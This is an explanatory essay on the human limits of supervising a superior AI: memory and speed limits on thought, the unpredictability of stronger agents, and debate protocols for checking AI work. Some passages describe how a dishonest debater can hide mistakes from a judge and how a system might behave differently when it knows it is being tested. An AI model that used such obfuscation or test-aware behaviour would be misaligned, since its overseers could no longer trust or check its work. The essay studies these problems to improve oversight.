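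Cowan counts in "chunks", groups that a person already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which contains twelve digits but only four chunks for a reader who knows the emergency number and James Bond. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan tested people on single words and on well-learned pairs of words, and kept their voices busy to prevent silent rehearsal. People recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or two.

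The exact number of items people can hold in mind is still in dispute, though the estimates here are all well below twenty. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes, so the limit depends on the material. *A balancing act of the brain*, a brain-imaging study, found that adults could manage about seven items, and suggests that they normally use four or five and keep the rest in reserve.

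People are also limited in how many factors they can relate to each other at once. Suppose a fertiliser helps tomatoes but not beans. That involves two variables, the fertiliser and the crop. If it helps tomatoes only in dry soil, there are three, and if that is true only in summer, there are four. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret charts showing relationships like these. They chose such charts because each factor changes the effect of the others, so a reader can't easily break the problem into smaller questions. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

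A supervisor with pencil and paper can partly get round Halford's limit. If five factors each have two settings, she can check all 32 combinations one by one without grasping the whole pattern. But the number of combinations doubles with each new factor. Forty factors give about 10<sup>12</sup> combinations, which would take her nearly 35,000 years to check at one a second. A computer could check them quickly if someone had programmed it to recognise a bad result. Halford's limit therefore mainly restricts understanding, and only sometimes checking.

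### How experts get round the limit

Chunking explains how people with such small working memories can do difficult intellectual work. Chunks can contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of writing, in which strokes form letters, which form words, then phrases, then paragraphs. A child learning to read fills her working memory with the letters of one word, while an adult no longer notices the letters and can use that space for ideas.

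Chunking can greatly increase how much a person recalls. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who practised recalling digits for more than 230 hours. At the start he could repeat about seven, and by the end he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times, which he then arranged into larger groups. When the researchers tested him on letters instead, he could recall only about six. He had built up a store of chunks for digits, but his working memory had not grown.

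A physics student has to trust the mathematics of quantum mechanics and calculate even simple results step by step. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), an experienced physicist often knows roughly what the answer should be before doing the full calculation, and senses when a conclusion is wrong.

So a limit of four chunks does not imply a limit on how complicated a subject people can master, but it does mean that mastery takes time. The student needed months to learn to chunk digits, and a scientist needs years to learn a field. If a superior mind developed new ideas faster than people could learn them as chunks, its supervisors would always be beginners.

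Chunking can also hide how the parts of a chunk relate. A driver who reads her speed from a dial can treat it as a single number. To see how the speed would change if she covered the same distance in half the time, she has to unpack it into distance and time. When many factors interact, a supervisor may not know which chunks to unpack.

### Ten bits a second

The other measured limit is speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

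They work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They ignore how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that does not change the text.

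People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second before he had to solve anything. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five. Zheng and Meister collected some higher figures, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits a second is therefore a rough average, and some tasks exceed it several times over.

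Even the highest of these rates is tiny compared with what the senses supply. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube video at about 8 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than four gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

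Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told Carl Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Supervisors have to read, compare and decide consciously, so the higher rate would do little to help them.

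Zheng and Meister also consider whether people absorb a lot from their surroundings without noticing. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a world with few other angles. They calculate that the kittens learned only about two bits even if their brains adapted perfectly, because "most lines are close to vertical" is a very simple fact.

A more serious problem is that bits do not measure how much thought went into a choice. If only two verdicts are possible, a judge who spends a month on a case and then says "guilty" conveys at most one bit. *Information Theory and Cognition* recalls that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned against applying it carelessly in other fields. The theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while someone studying thought usually wants to know about one particular message. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*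 (2026) stresses that the figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. We can therefore learn something from it about how much material people can get through, but little about how deep an idea they can understand.

Slowness alone can cause trouble for a supervisor. At an estimated one bit per character, a report of a million words contains about five million bits. Reading it without pausing to think would take between 31 and 50 hours at the reading speeds that Zheng and Meister list. People can't shorten this by reading several reports at once, because they can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, their slowness would be much less of a puzzle.

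This makes it harder for people to add speed in the way Deutsch suggests. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high speed because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in their study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get round the limit.

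Nobody has shown that it is impossible to speed up conscious thought itself by changing the brain. Until engineers do this, a computer working alongside the brain can do a trillion operations in a second, but the person will still learn about them only as fast as she can read. She will understand the result only if the computer's work has a short explanation.

### Brains with tools and colleagues

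The limits discussed so far apply to single brains. Boudry and colleagues distinguish these bare brains from "scaffolded" brains, which have the help of writing, instruments, mathematics, computers and other people. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can study it because instruments turn it into something they can see. Scaffolding extends thought in the same way. No scientist could predict the future climate in her head, but scientists can write down the equations and let computers solve them. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls such calculations "externalized deductions" and notes that human short-term memory does not limit them.

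Human brains have hardly changed in the past 40,000 years, but we now have theories of curved space-time and quantum physics. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth at the start of that period. The aliens might have wrongly reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand either subject without a change in their biology.

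People can also build one tool on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Once people were used to orbits, the physicist Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system to explain the atom. Because people can combine such tools without any obvious end, Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed has to show that no possible combination would help. That is hard to show, and McGinn has not shown it for consciousness. A supervisor, however, needs tools that already exist when she has to make a decision.

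The same difference in time affects how people would run into a limit. Boudry and colleagues say mysterians tend to imagine science hitting a wall. They themselves think it more likely that science would sink slowly into a swamp, with each step forward taking more effort than the last. In that case, progress might never stop completely. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that every advance makes the next one harder and increases the need to divide the work.

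Patel suggested to Deutsch that research has become less productive over the past fifty years, as if scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. Deutsch instead blamed university culture and said that people could undo the damage. They may both be partly right, and we can't tell from a general slowdown in research whether the cause is the difficulty of the problems or the way people organise the work.

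If cognitive limits only slow human understanding rather than block it, we can be more hopeful about what humanity might eventually know. This is much less reassuring for supervision, because even a temporary limit can cause trouble. If a machine could work out in a month what would take people a century, its supervisors would fall behind even though they could eventually understand it all.

### What a group knows and no member does

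The strongest kind of scaffolding is other people. Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community understands the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, even though probably no single scientist understands every detail of it. Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension", and thinks we look for understanding inside one head only because we are attached to the idea of the lone genius.

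A critic can accept that a group knows more than its members and still doubt that it always understands more. Understanding something includes being able to foresee related cases, which often requires someone to combine two facts. If one member knows the first fact and another knows the second, the group may never draw the conclusion. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, while another showed that fish oil could produce the opposite changes. Together they suggested that fish oil might help these patients, but almost nobody had read both sets.

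Swanson solved the problem by reading both literatures. In groups, one specialist usually summarises a result, and another uses the summary as a single chunk without knowing how the first obtained it. This works well when the parts of a problem are nearly independent. A physicist looking for a new particle can rely on a colleague's calibration of the detector if the calibration doesn't depend on which particle she is looking for.

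Splitting a problem into parts works badly when everything depends on everything else, as in Halford's charts. Suppose five reviewers each examine one part of a superior mind's plan, and the plan is dangerous only when all five parts operate together. Every reviewer could correctly report that her part was safe. A sixth person who combined the reports would help only if they contained the details that mattered, and the reviewers would have had to decide what to leave out before anyone knew what those details were. A computer could search the whole plan for dangerous combinations, but the reviewers would then be relying on the search being sound instead of on their own understanding of the plan.

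## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Premise 3 is that people lack the capacities needed to understand a qualitatively superior mind, predict it or check its work. The claim is most plausible for prediction, because there is a short argument, based on an idea from science fiction, that nobody can foresee every move of a more capable agent.

### Characters smarter than their author

Vernor Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified. Vinge considered a sequel about the first amplified human, but when he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell turned it down, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that writers have to keep such characters offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise, or after they have gone senile.

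*Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, says, in AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's rephrasing, that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. To know what a smarter character would think of, an author would have to think of it too. Authors can cheat a little by planting a useful tool in an earlier chapter, picking only puzzles that the character can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. That makes the character faster than the author, but the author still has to come up with every idea.

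Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to real agents, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So anyone who can't play that well, including the people who programmed Deep Blue, can't predict its moves.

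Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this claim to tasks too complicated for perfect play, and to people predicting without a machine. The second restriction matters because anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it to find out its next move. A supervisor could do the same with an AI system, but she would still have to judge whether the action it chose was good.

An experiment with neural networks shows that predicting a strong chess player's choices is closely tied to playing well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on about 15 billion move ratings from Stockfish 16, a chess program much stronger than any human. The networks learned to predict how Stockfish would rate each legal move, without searching through possible continuations. The best of them played at grandmaster level against people online. According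 to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), it picked Stockfish's preferred move 63.5 per cent of the time. So even a partly accurate predictor can be a very strong player, as long as its wrong guesses are not blunders. An ordinary player probably can't come close to predicting Stockfish that well, because he could then play much better by making the moves he predicted.

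### Knowing the result but not the moves

People can predict that they will lose to a better player without knowing which moves that player will make. "Vingean uncertainty" is this combination of doubt about an agent's exact actions and confidence that it will reach its goal.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on the confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

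E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76. At 800 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the weaker player can expect about one point, from a single win or two draws.

Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). A good club player rated 2004 can therefore be almost certain of losing to him. But in a middlegame position with thirty legal moves, the club player may have only a vague idea which one Carlsen will choose.

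The gap between people and the best programs is larger still, though nobody can say exactly how large. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, puts Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list. That is 1,025 points above Carlsen's rating, which would give Stockfish an expected score of 0.997 against him. But Elo ratings only compare players within the same pool, and the programs on that list earned theirs by playing each other. The tester behind Stefan Pohl Computer Chess calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks there are no realistic human ratings for programs this strong.

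Yudkowsky uses an imaginary opponent to show how Vingean uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose the club player writes down, for every position, how likely he thinks Carlsen is to make each move, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any given turn, the player is exactly as unsure about the computer's move as he would be about Carlsen's. Yet he should beat the computer easily, because it will eventually give away a piece, while he expects to lose to Carlsen, who chooses his moves in order to win. If Carlsen makes a move that seemed unlikely, the player has probably missed something, whereas the same kind of move from the computer is probably a blunder.

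### Where an agent can surprise us

How well people can predict a more capable agent depends on the task. Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. No agent is uncontainable at noughts and crosses, because people can learn to play it perfectly, and even an unlimited mind can't beat perfect play.

The opposite of noughts and crosses is a "rich" domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich for us to the extent that it meets two conditions: the possible strategies are too many and too irregularly arranged for us to search for all the best ones, and our knowledge of how the domain works doesn't let us easily rule events out. Chess meets only the first condition. Nobody can search every possible game, but the rules guarantee that a bishop will never leave squares of its own colour. Human psychology meets both, because nobody has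 a complete list of what might persuade or frighten a person, or a set of rules that limits what could.

A game of chess between real people is also rich. *real is rich* points out that a player could bribe the opponent with candy, drug him or switch the pieces when he isn't looking. When the club player forecasts how he will lose to Carlsen, he assumes Carlsen will stick to chess. Supervisors of an AI system that can send messages and spend money can't so easily make a similar assumption.

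In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. He might think of diverting a stream through the living room. He would not expect an air conditioner to work if he saw its blueprint, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or how electricity can drive a motor. He could presumably learn these things, as Deutsch would insist, but not before he had to decide whether to build it. He could also switch on the finished machine and feel the cold air, so people can sometimes check a solution afterwards even if they couldn't recognise it in advance.

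Some people expect a superior mind to surprise us by using laws of nature we haven't discovered, because they doubt that our generation is the first to know all the important ones. The best reply is that we do know some domains well. Chemists understand ordinary chemical reactions well enough to say that no mind will use them to turn lead into gold. Another reply draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, which is weak evidence that no mind will discover it. These arguments limit what a superior mind could do in physics and chemistry, but they do little to limit what it could do by talking to people.

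An agent can also surprise people without being more capable than they are. In one well-known experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random variations and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The algorithm connected the transistors into a radio, which picked up a signal from nearby equipment. The program was much less capable than the researchers, but it searched designs they would not have considered. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) suggests a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The radio is a counterexample. It also shows why supervisors can't assume that a strange action is brilliant. Unless the agent has a record like Carlsen's, the action could just as well be a mistake.

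### When the goal is unknown

The club player can predict that he will lose because he knows that Carlsen wants to win. People are often unsure, however, what an AI system's goal is. Developers reward a system for certain behaviour during training, but several goals could lead to that behaviour. If they are wrong about which goal it has acquired, greater capability makes the system more likely to achieve something they did not intend.

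Watching how a system behaves may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses what outsiders can infer if they see an AI's decisions but not its internal model of the world. Different internal models can fit the same observations but lead to different decisions when circumstances change. For example, a delivery robot that has always kept to the path through a park might be avoiding the grass, or the path might have been the quickest route. Its owners may not find out which until a fallen tree blocks the path.

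The paper distinguishes two degrees of predictability in a new situation. Under "weak" predictability, observers can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every model that fits what they have seen. Under "strong" predictability, they can rule out all decisions but one. The robot's owners might be able to predict that it won't drive into the pond, but not whether it will cross the grass. Weak predictability would be enough for safety if it ruled out every dangerous decision, but the owners still have to make assumptions about how the robot's internal model relates to the evidence they have seen.

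People can make some predictions without knowing an agent's final goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which explorers find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy and materials, so we can expect very different minds to seek them. But a supervisor could not use this to determine whether a particular request for more computing power was harmless.

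Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, is more optimistic about long-range prediction. He argues that a superintelligence could make the world conform to its values, so we might predict the future by working out what its creators will value. His forecast depends on the creators passing their values on, because otherwise we would not know the superintelligence's goal.

### Limits on the superior mind's own predictions

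A superior mind would also have to predict the world around it, and some events are impossible for any mind to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as its main example. After about ten days, detailed simulations give worse forecasts than historical averages do.

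More intelligence or better instruments would do little to extend forecasts of a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would add only ten days of useful forecasts, and measuring them a million times more precisely would add twenty. Quantum physics also limits how precise the measurements can be. A superior mind might still predict the system's statistics, such as how often it rains in April, but in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

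AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and machines have far surpassed them at chess. In pinball, neither a person nor a superintelligence could plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first. A superintelligence could still outplay a person by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

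AI Impacts applies the same idea to people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, small errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would then soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not rehearse a conversation on the copy to find the exact words that would persuade the person. But good salespeople persuade customers without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable and that a superintelligence might be better than us at persuasion, and it presents its points as a starting point for discussion.

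Chaos is also less of an obstacle to an agent that can correct its course. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind, but she can reach the harbour by adjusting the sails as she goes, and a superior mind could pursue its goals in the same way. So chaos mainly gives us reason to doubt stories in which a machine sets off a long chain of events ending in disaster with one carefully chosen sentence. It does not make the machine any easier for its supervisors to predict.

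Prediction is also limited when the agent being predicted can react to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people may change their behaviour once they expect an AI to predict it. During the "meme stock" craze, for example, companies took advantage of investors' unrealistic expectations by selling new shares at inflated prices. Supervisors could have the same problem with a superior mind. If it knew which tests they used to forecast its behaviour, it might behave differently in those tests than elsewhere.

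### Whether unpredictability rules out safety

Yampolskiy draws a much stronger conclusion from the argument about prediction. He offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

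Therefore, no person can accurately predict its decisions.

He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

At most, the proof shows that nobody can predict every decision unaided. People might still predict many of them, and Yampolskiy agrees that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose exact course people can find out only by running every step. They found that simpler models that ignore the details could sometimes reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such a process.

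The conclusion about safety depends on the premise that a system is safe only if people can predict its specific actions, which isn't true in general. Nobody can predict all of Stockfish's moves, yet people run it on their phones without worrying because they know it can do little except choose chess moves. Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers only need to know how the program they are using will behave, and they can sometimes write it so that they can prove this.

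If "100% safe" means nothing could go wrong, the conclusion is true but not very informative, since no bridge or medicine is safe in that sense either. Yampolskiy himself says people can still aim for safer AI, because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

People already rely on experts whose actions they can't predict. A patient doesn't know where a surgeon will make each cut, but she knows what the operation is for and can find out how the surgeon's earlier patients fared. An AI system that designs its own successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do, a similar problem that researchers call Vingean reflection. The patient's trust is reasonable because she has good evidence of the surgeon's aims and because the surgeon's options in an operating theatre are limited. The supervisors of a superior mind working in a rich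 domain might have neither assurance.

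## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Someone who can't foresee a superior mind's answer may still be able to check it. If so, premise 3 fails for checking, and people could supervise such a mind by accepting only work that passes the check. The main theoretical case for this comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

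### Solving a puzzle and checking it

In a sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. This can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished grid is trivial, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The checker looks through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

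The difference between checking and solving a Sudoku grows with the size of the grid. A 100-by-100 grid has 300 rows, columns and boxes of 100 numbers each, so the checker reads 30,000 numbers. Nobody knows a method of solving such grids that always avoids an impossibly long search. A task takes "polynomial" time if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the task's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what computers can manage. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this grid have a solution?" is in NP because the completed grid is the proof.

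This definition requires a short proof only when the answer is "yes". If a mind says a grid has no solution, it can't show us a completed one, and there may be no short proof of any other kind. Supervisors often want to verify claims like this, such as that a program has no security holes.

Most researchers believe that some NP problems lie outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it. Nobody had proved this by December 2026, but in October of that year, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog *Computational Complexity*, OpenAI disproved a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned puzzles such as choosing party guests to satisfy a list of conditions like "Ann comes, or Bill comes, or Carl stays away". With *n* possible guests there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, and according to the hypothesis the time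 needed to solve the hardest such puzzles also grows exponentially with *n*.

So finding answers to these puzzles is easier than the hypothesis allowed, but it could still be far harder than checking them. A method whose time grew as 2<sup>√n</sup> would be fast enough to refute the hypothesis, yet with 10,000 guests it would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The proof also didn't make checking harder. Even if somebody proved that P equals NP, the gap would close because answers had become easier to find, and supervisors could still check them as well as before.

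### Questioning a stronger mind

Some true claims have no proof short enough to read, but people can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a friend says she can distinguish two brands of cola that taste the same to you. You toss a coin to choose a brand, pour it where she can't see, and ask her which it is. If you repeat this 20 times and she is guessing, she has about one chance in a million of being right every time. If she gets all 20 right, you have very good evidence that she can tell the brands apart, even though you can't.

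In an interactive proof, a "verifier" with limited computing power asks unpredictable questions of a "prover" that may be far more powerful and may lie. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can use this method to check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go on a board of any size if both sides play perfectly.

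His method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one will almost certainly have to lie again when the verifier asks about a random point. This repeats until the verifier reaches a value she can calculate herself.

This is encouraging for supervision, because even a very strong prover can cheat only by luck. But the verifier needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and nobody can write one for a question like "Is this contract fair?", which people can only judge case by case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that depend on a "black box", which the verifier can consult but not look inside. Their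 remedy is to make two provers compete.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate between two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, in *AI safety via debate*. Both systems see the same question, and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

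Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports, but she can decide whether Bob is right about the express service. The debate stays short because each debater chooses the strongest objection available, so it follows a single line of argument.

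The same method can shorten the checking of a long calculation. Suppose Alice defends the result of a calculation with 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps, and the judge needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all would take about two years without a break. To avoid this, Alice states what the calculation had produced by its midpoint. If her final result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint result for that half, and Bob chooses again. Each round halves the disputed section, so after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check in a minute. If Alice was honest throughout, that step will be correct whichever halves Bob chose, and he loses.

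Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of a step he says is wrong. If the calculation is a network of 2<sup>20</sup> simple yes-or-no operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means and three more for its two inputs and its output. At the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human thought, the judge could take in all 23 bits in under three seconds.

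These results assume that the debaters can compute anything. In particular, Bob always knows which half contains the mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

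Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that a number this size is not prime, even though its factors may be extremely hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number *X* and argues that no factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. Bob knows that one of these statements must be false, but to say which, he would need to know where the factors are, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. If he guesses, Alice can split the range again.

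Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Alice's argument looks so different from an honest one. In their physics debates, dishonest arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To make a dishonest argument of this kind, a debater supports her answer with a related claim that she thinks is about as likely to be true as false, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the mistake could be almost anywhere.

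If the calculation of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps contains one mistake and nobody knows where it is, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. For an even chance, she would have to check half the steps, which would take her a year. She also can't treat Bob's inability to find the mistake as a sign that Alice is honest. A dishonest Bob could claim that a correct argument must be wrong somewhere, and almost every step the judge checked would look fine whether or not the argument contained a mistake.

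Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. They add that experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even though they cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check. The expert may rely on concepts that took years of experience to form. Much of a superior mind's knowledge might be like this.

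### Writing everything out, or giving odds

Doubly efficient debate, a 2023 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob, a machine, can read all of it and predict how a person would judge each step. He points to a bad step, and the human judge looks only at that one. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a person could check a contract of any length by reading a few sentences.

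This works for the million-step calculation, which a computer can easily read in full. It doesn't help if the complete argument is too long for Alice to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this could happen because the version people can judge may be vastly longer than the one the AI uses. If the length of the human version were the square of the AI version's length, a million steps would become a trillion.

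*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. At the last level, human judgement settles the matter. Alice earns points for identifying errors in Bob's estimates, and more for larger errors.

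Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a mistake she can't find herself.

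An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every smaller question that comes up and her argument is "stable", which means that slight doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If she has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, and the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. Three of the researchers found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

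*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that it holds for each individual question. In this version, Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published studies support a drug. If she counts 66 in favour but the majority is really against it, at least 17 of the 66 must be mistaken or misreported, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by checking a single study at random. If she counts only 50 in favour, one bad study could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore penalise her for relying on such a narrow majority.

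If each study's reliability depended on 99 further claims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for five levels, the bottom level would contain about 9.5 billion claims. With a one-in-four chance of success at each level, Bob would still catch a lie in at least one debate in 1,024 on average, so a few thousand repetitions would almost certainly expose it.

But many important arguments, including the 2<sup>20</sup>-step calculation, fail if a single step is wrong. If Bob chooses a half at random in each of the 20 rounds, his chance of reaching the one bad step is one in 2<sup>20</sup>, the same as if he had picked a step at random. Li and colleagues prove that no debate protocol can do substantially better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. Together, Bob and the judge have to examine a number of steps proportional to the total, about a million.

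This restriction is serious because software and mathematical proofs often depend on every part being right. Mathematicians can avoid it by using a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its language. Where steps need human judgement, supervisors would have to insist on arguments with plenty of independent support and accept sometimes rejecting a correct answer.

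### From the rules to a trained system

A debate protocol can reward honesty even if developers can't train systems to play it well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn from the judge's verdicts how she will decide. In some cases, two debaters who oppose each other never learn to give the right answers, while two who cooperate would learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

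Lechner and colleagues also find that a judge's errors can cause the learner to make even more errors. In ordinary online learning, a system that sometimes receives wrong labels can reduce its error rate to roughly the rate of wrong labels. But they construct debates in which *k* wrong verdicts force the learner to make several times *k* mistakes, and for some problems that multiple can be as large as they choose. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often practical training would resemble them.

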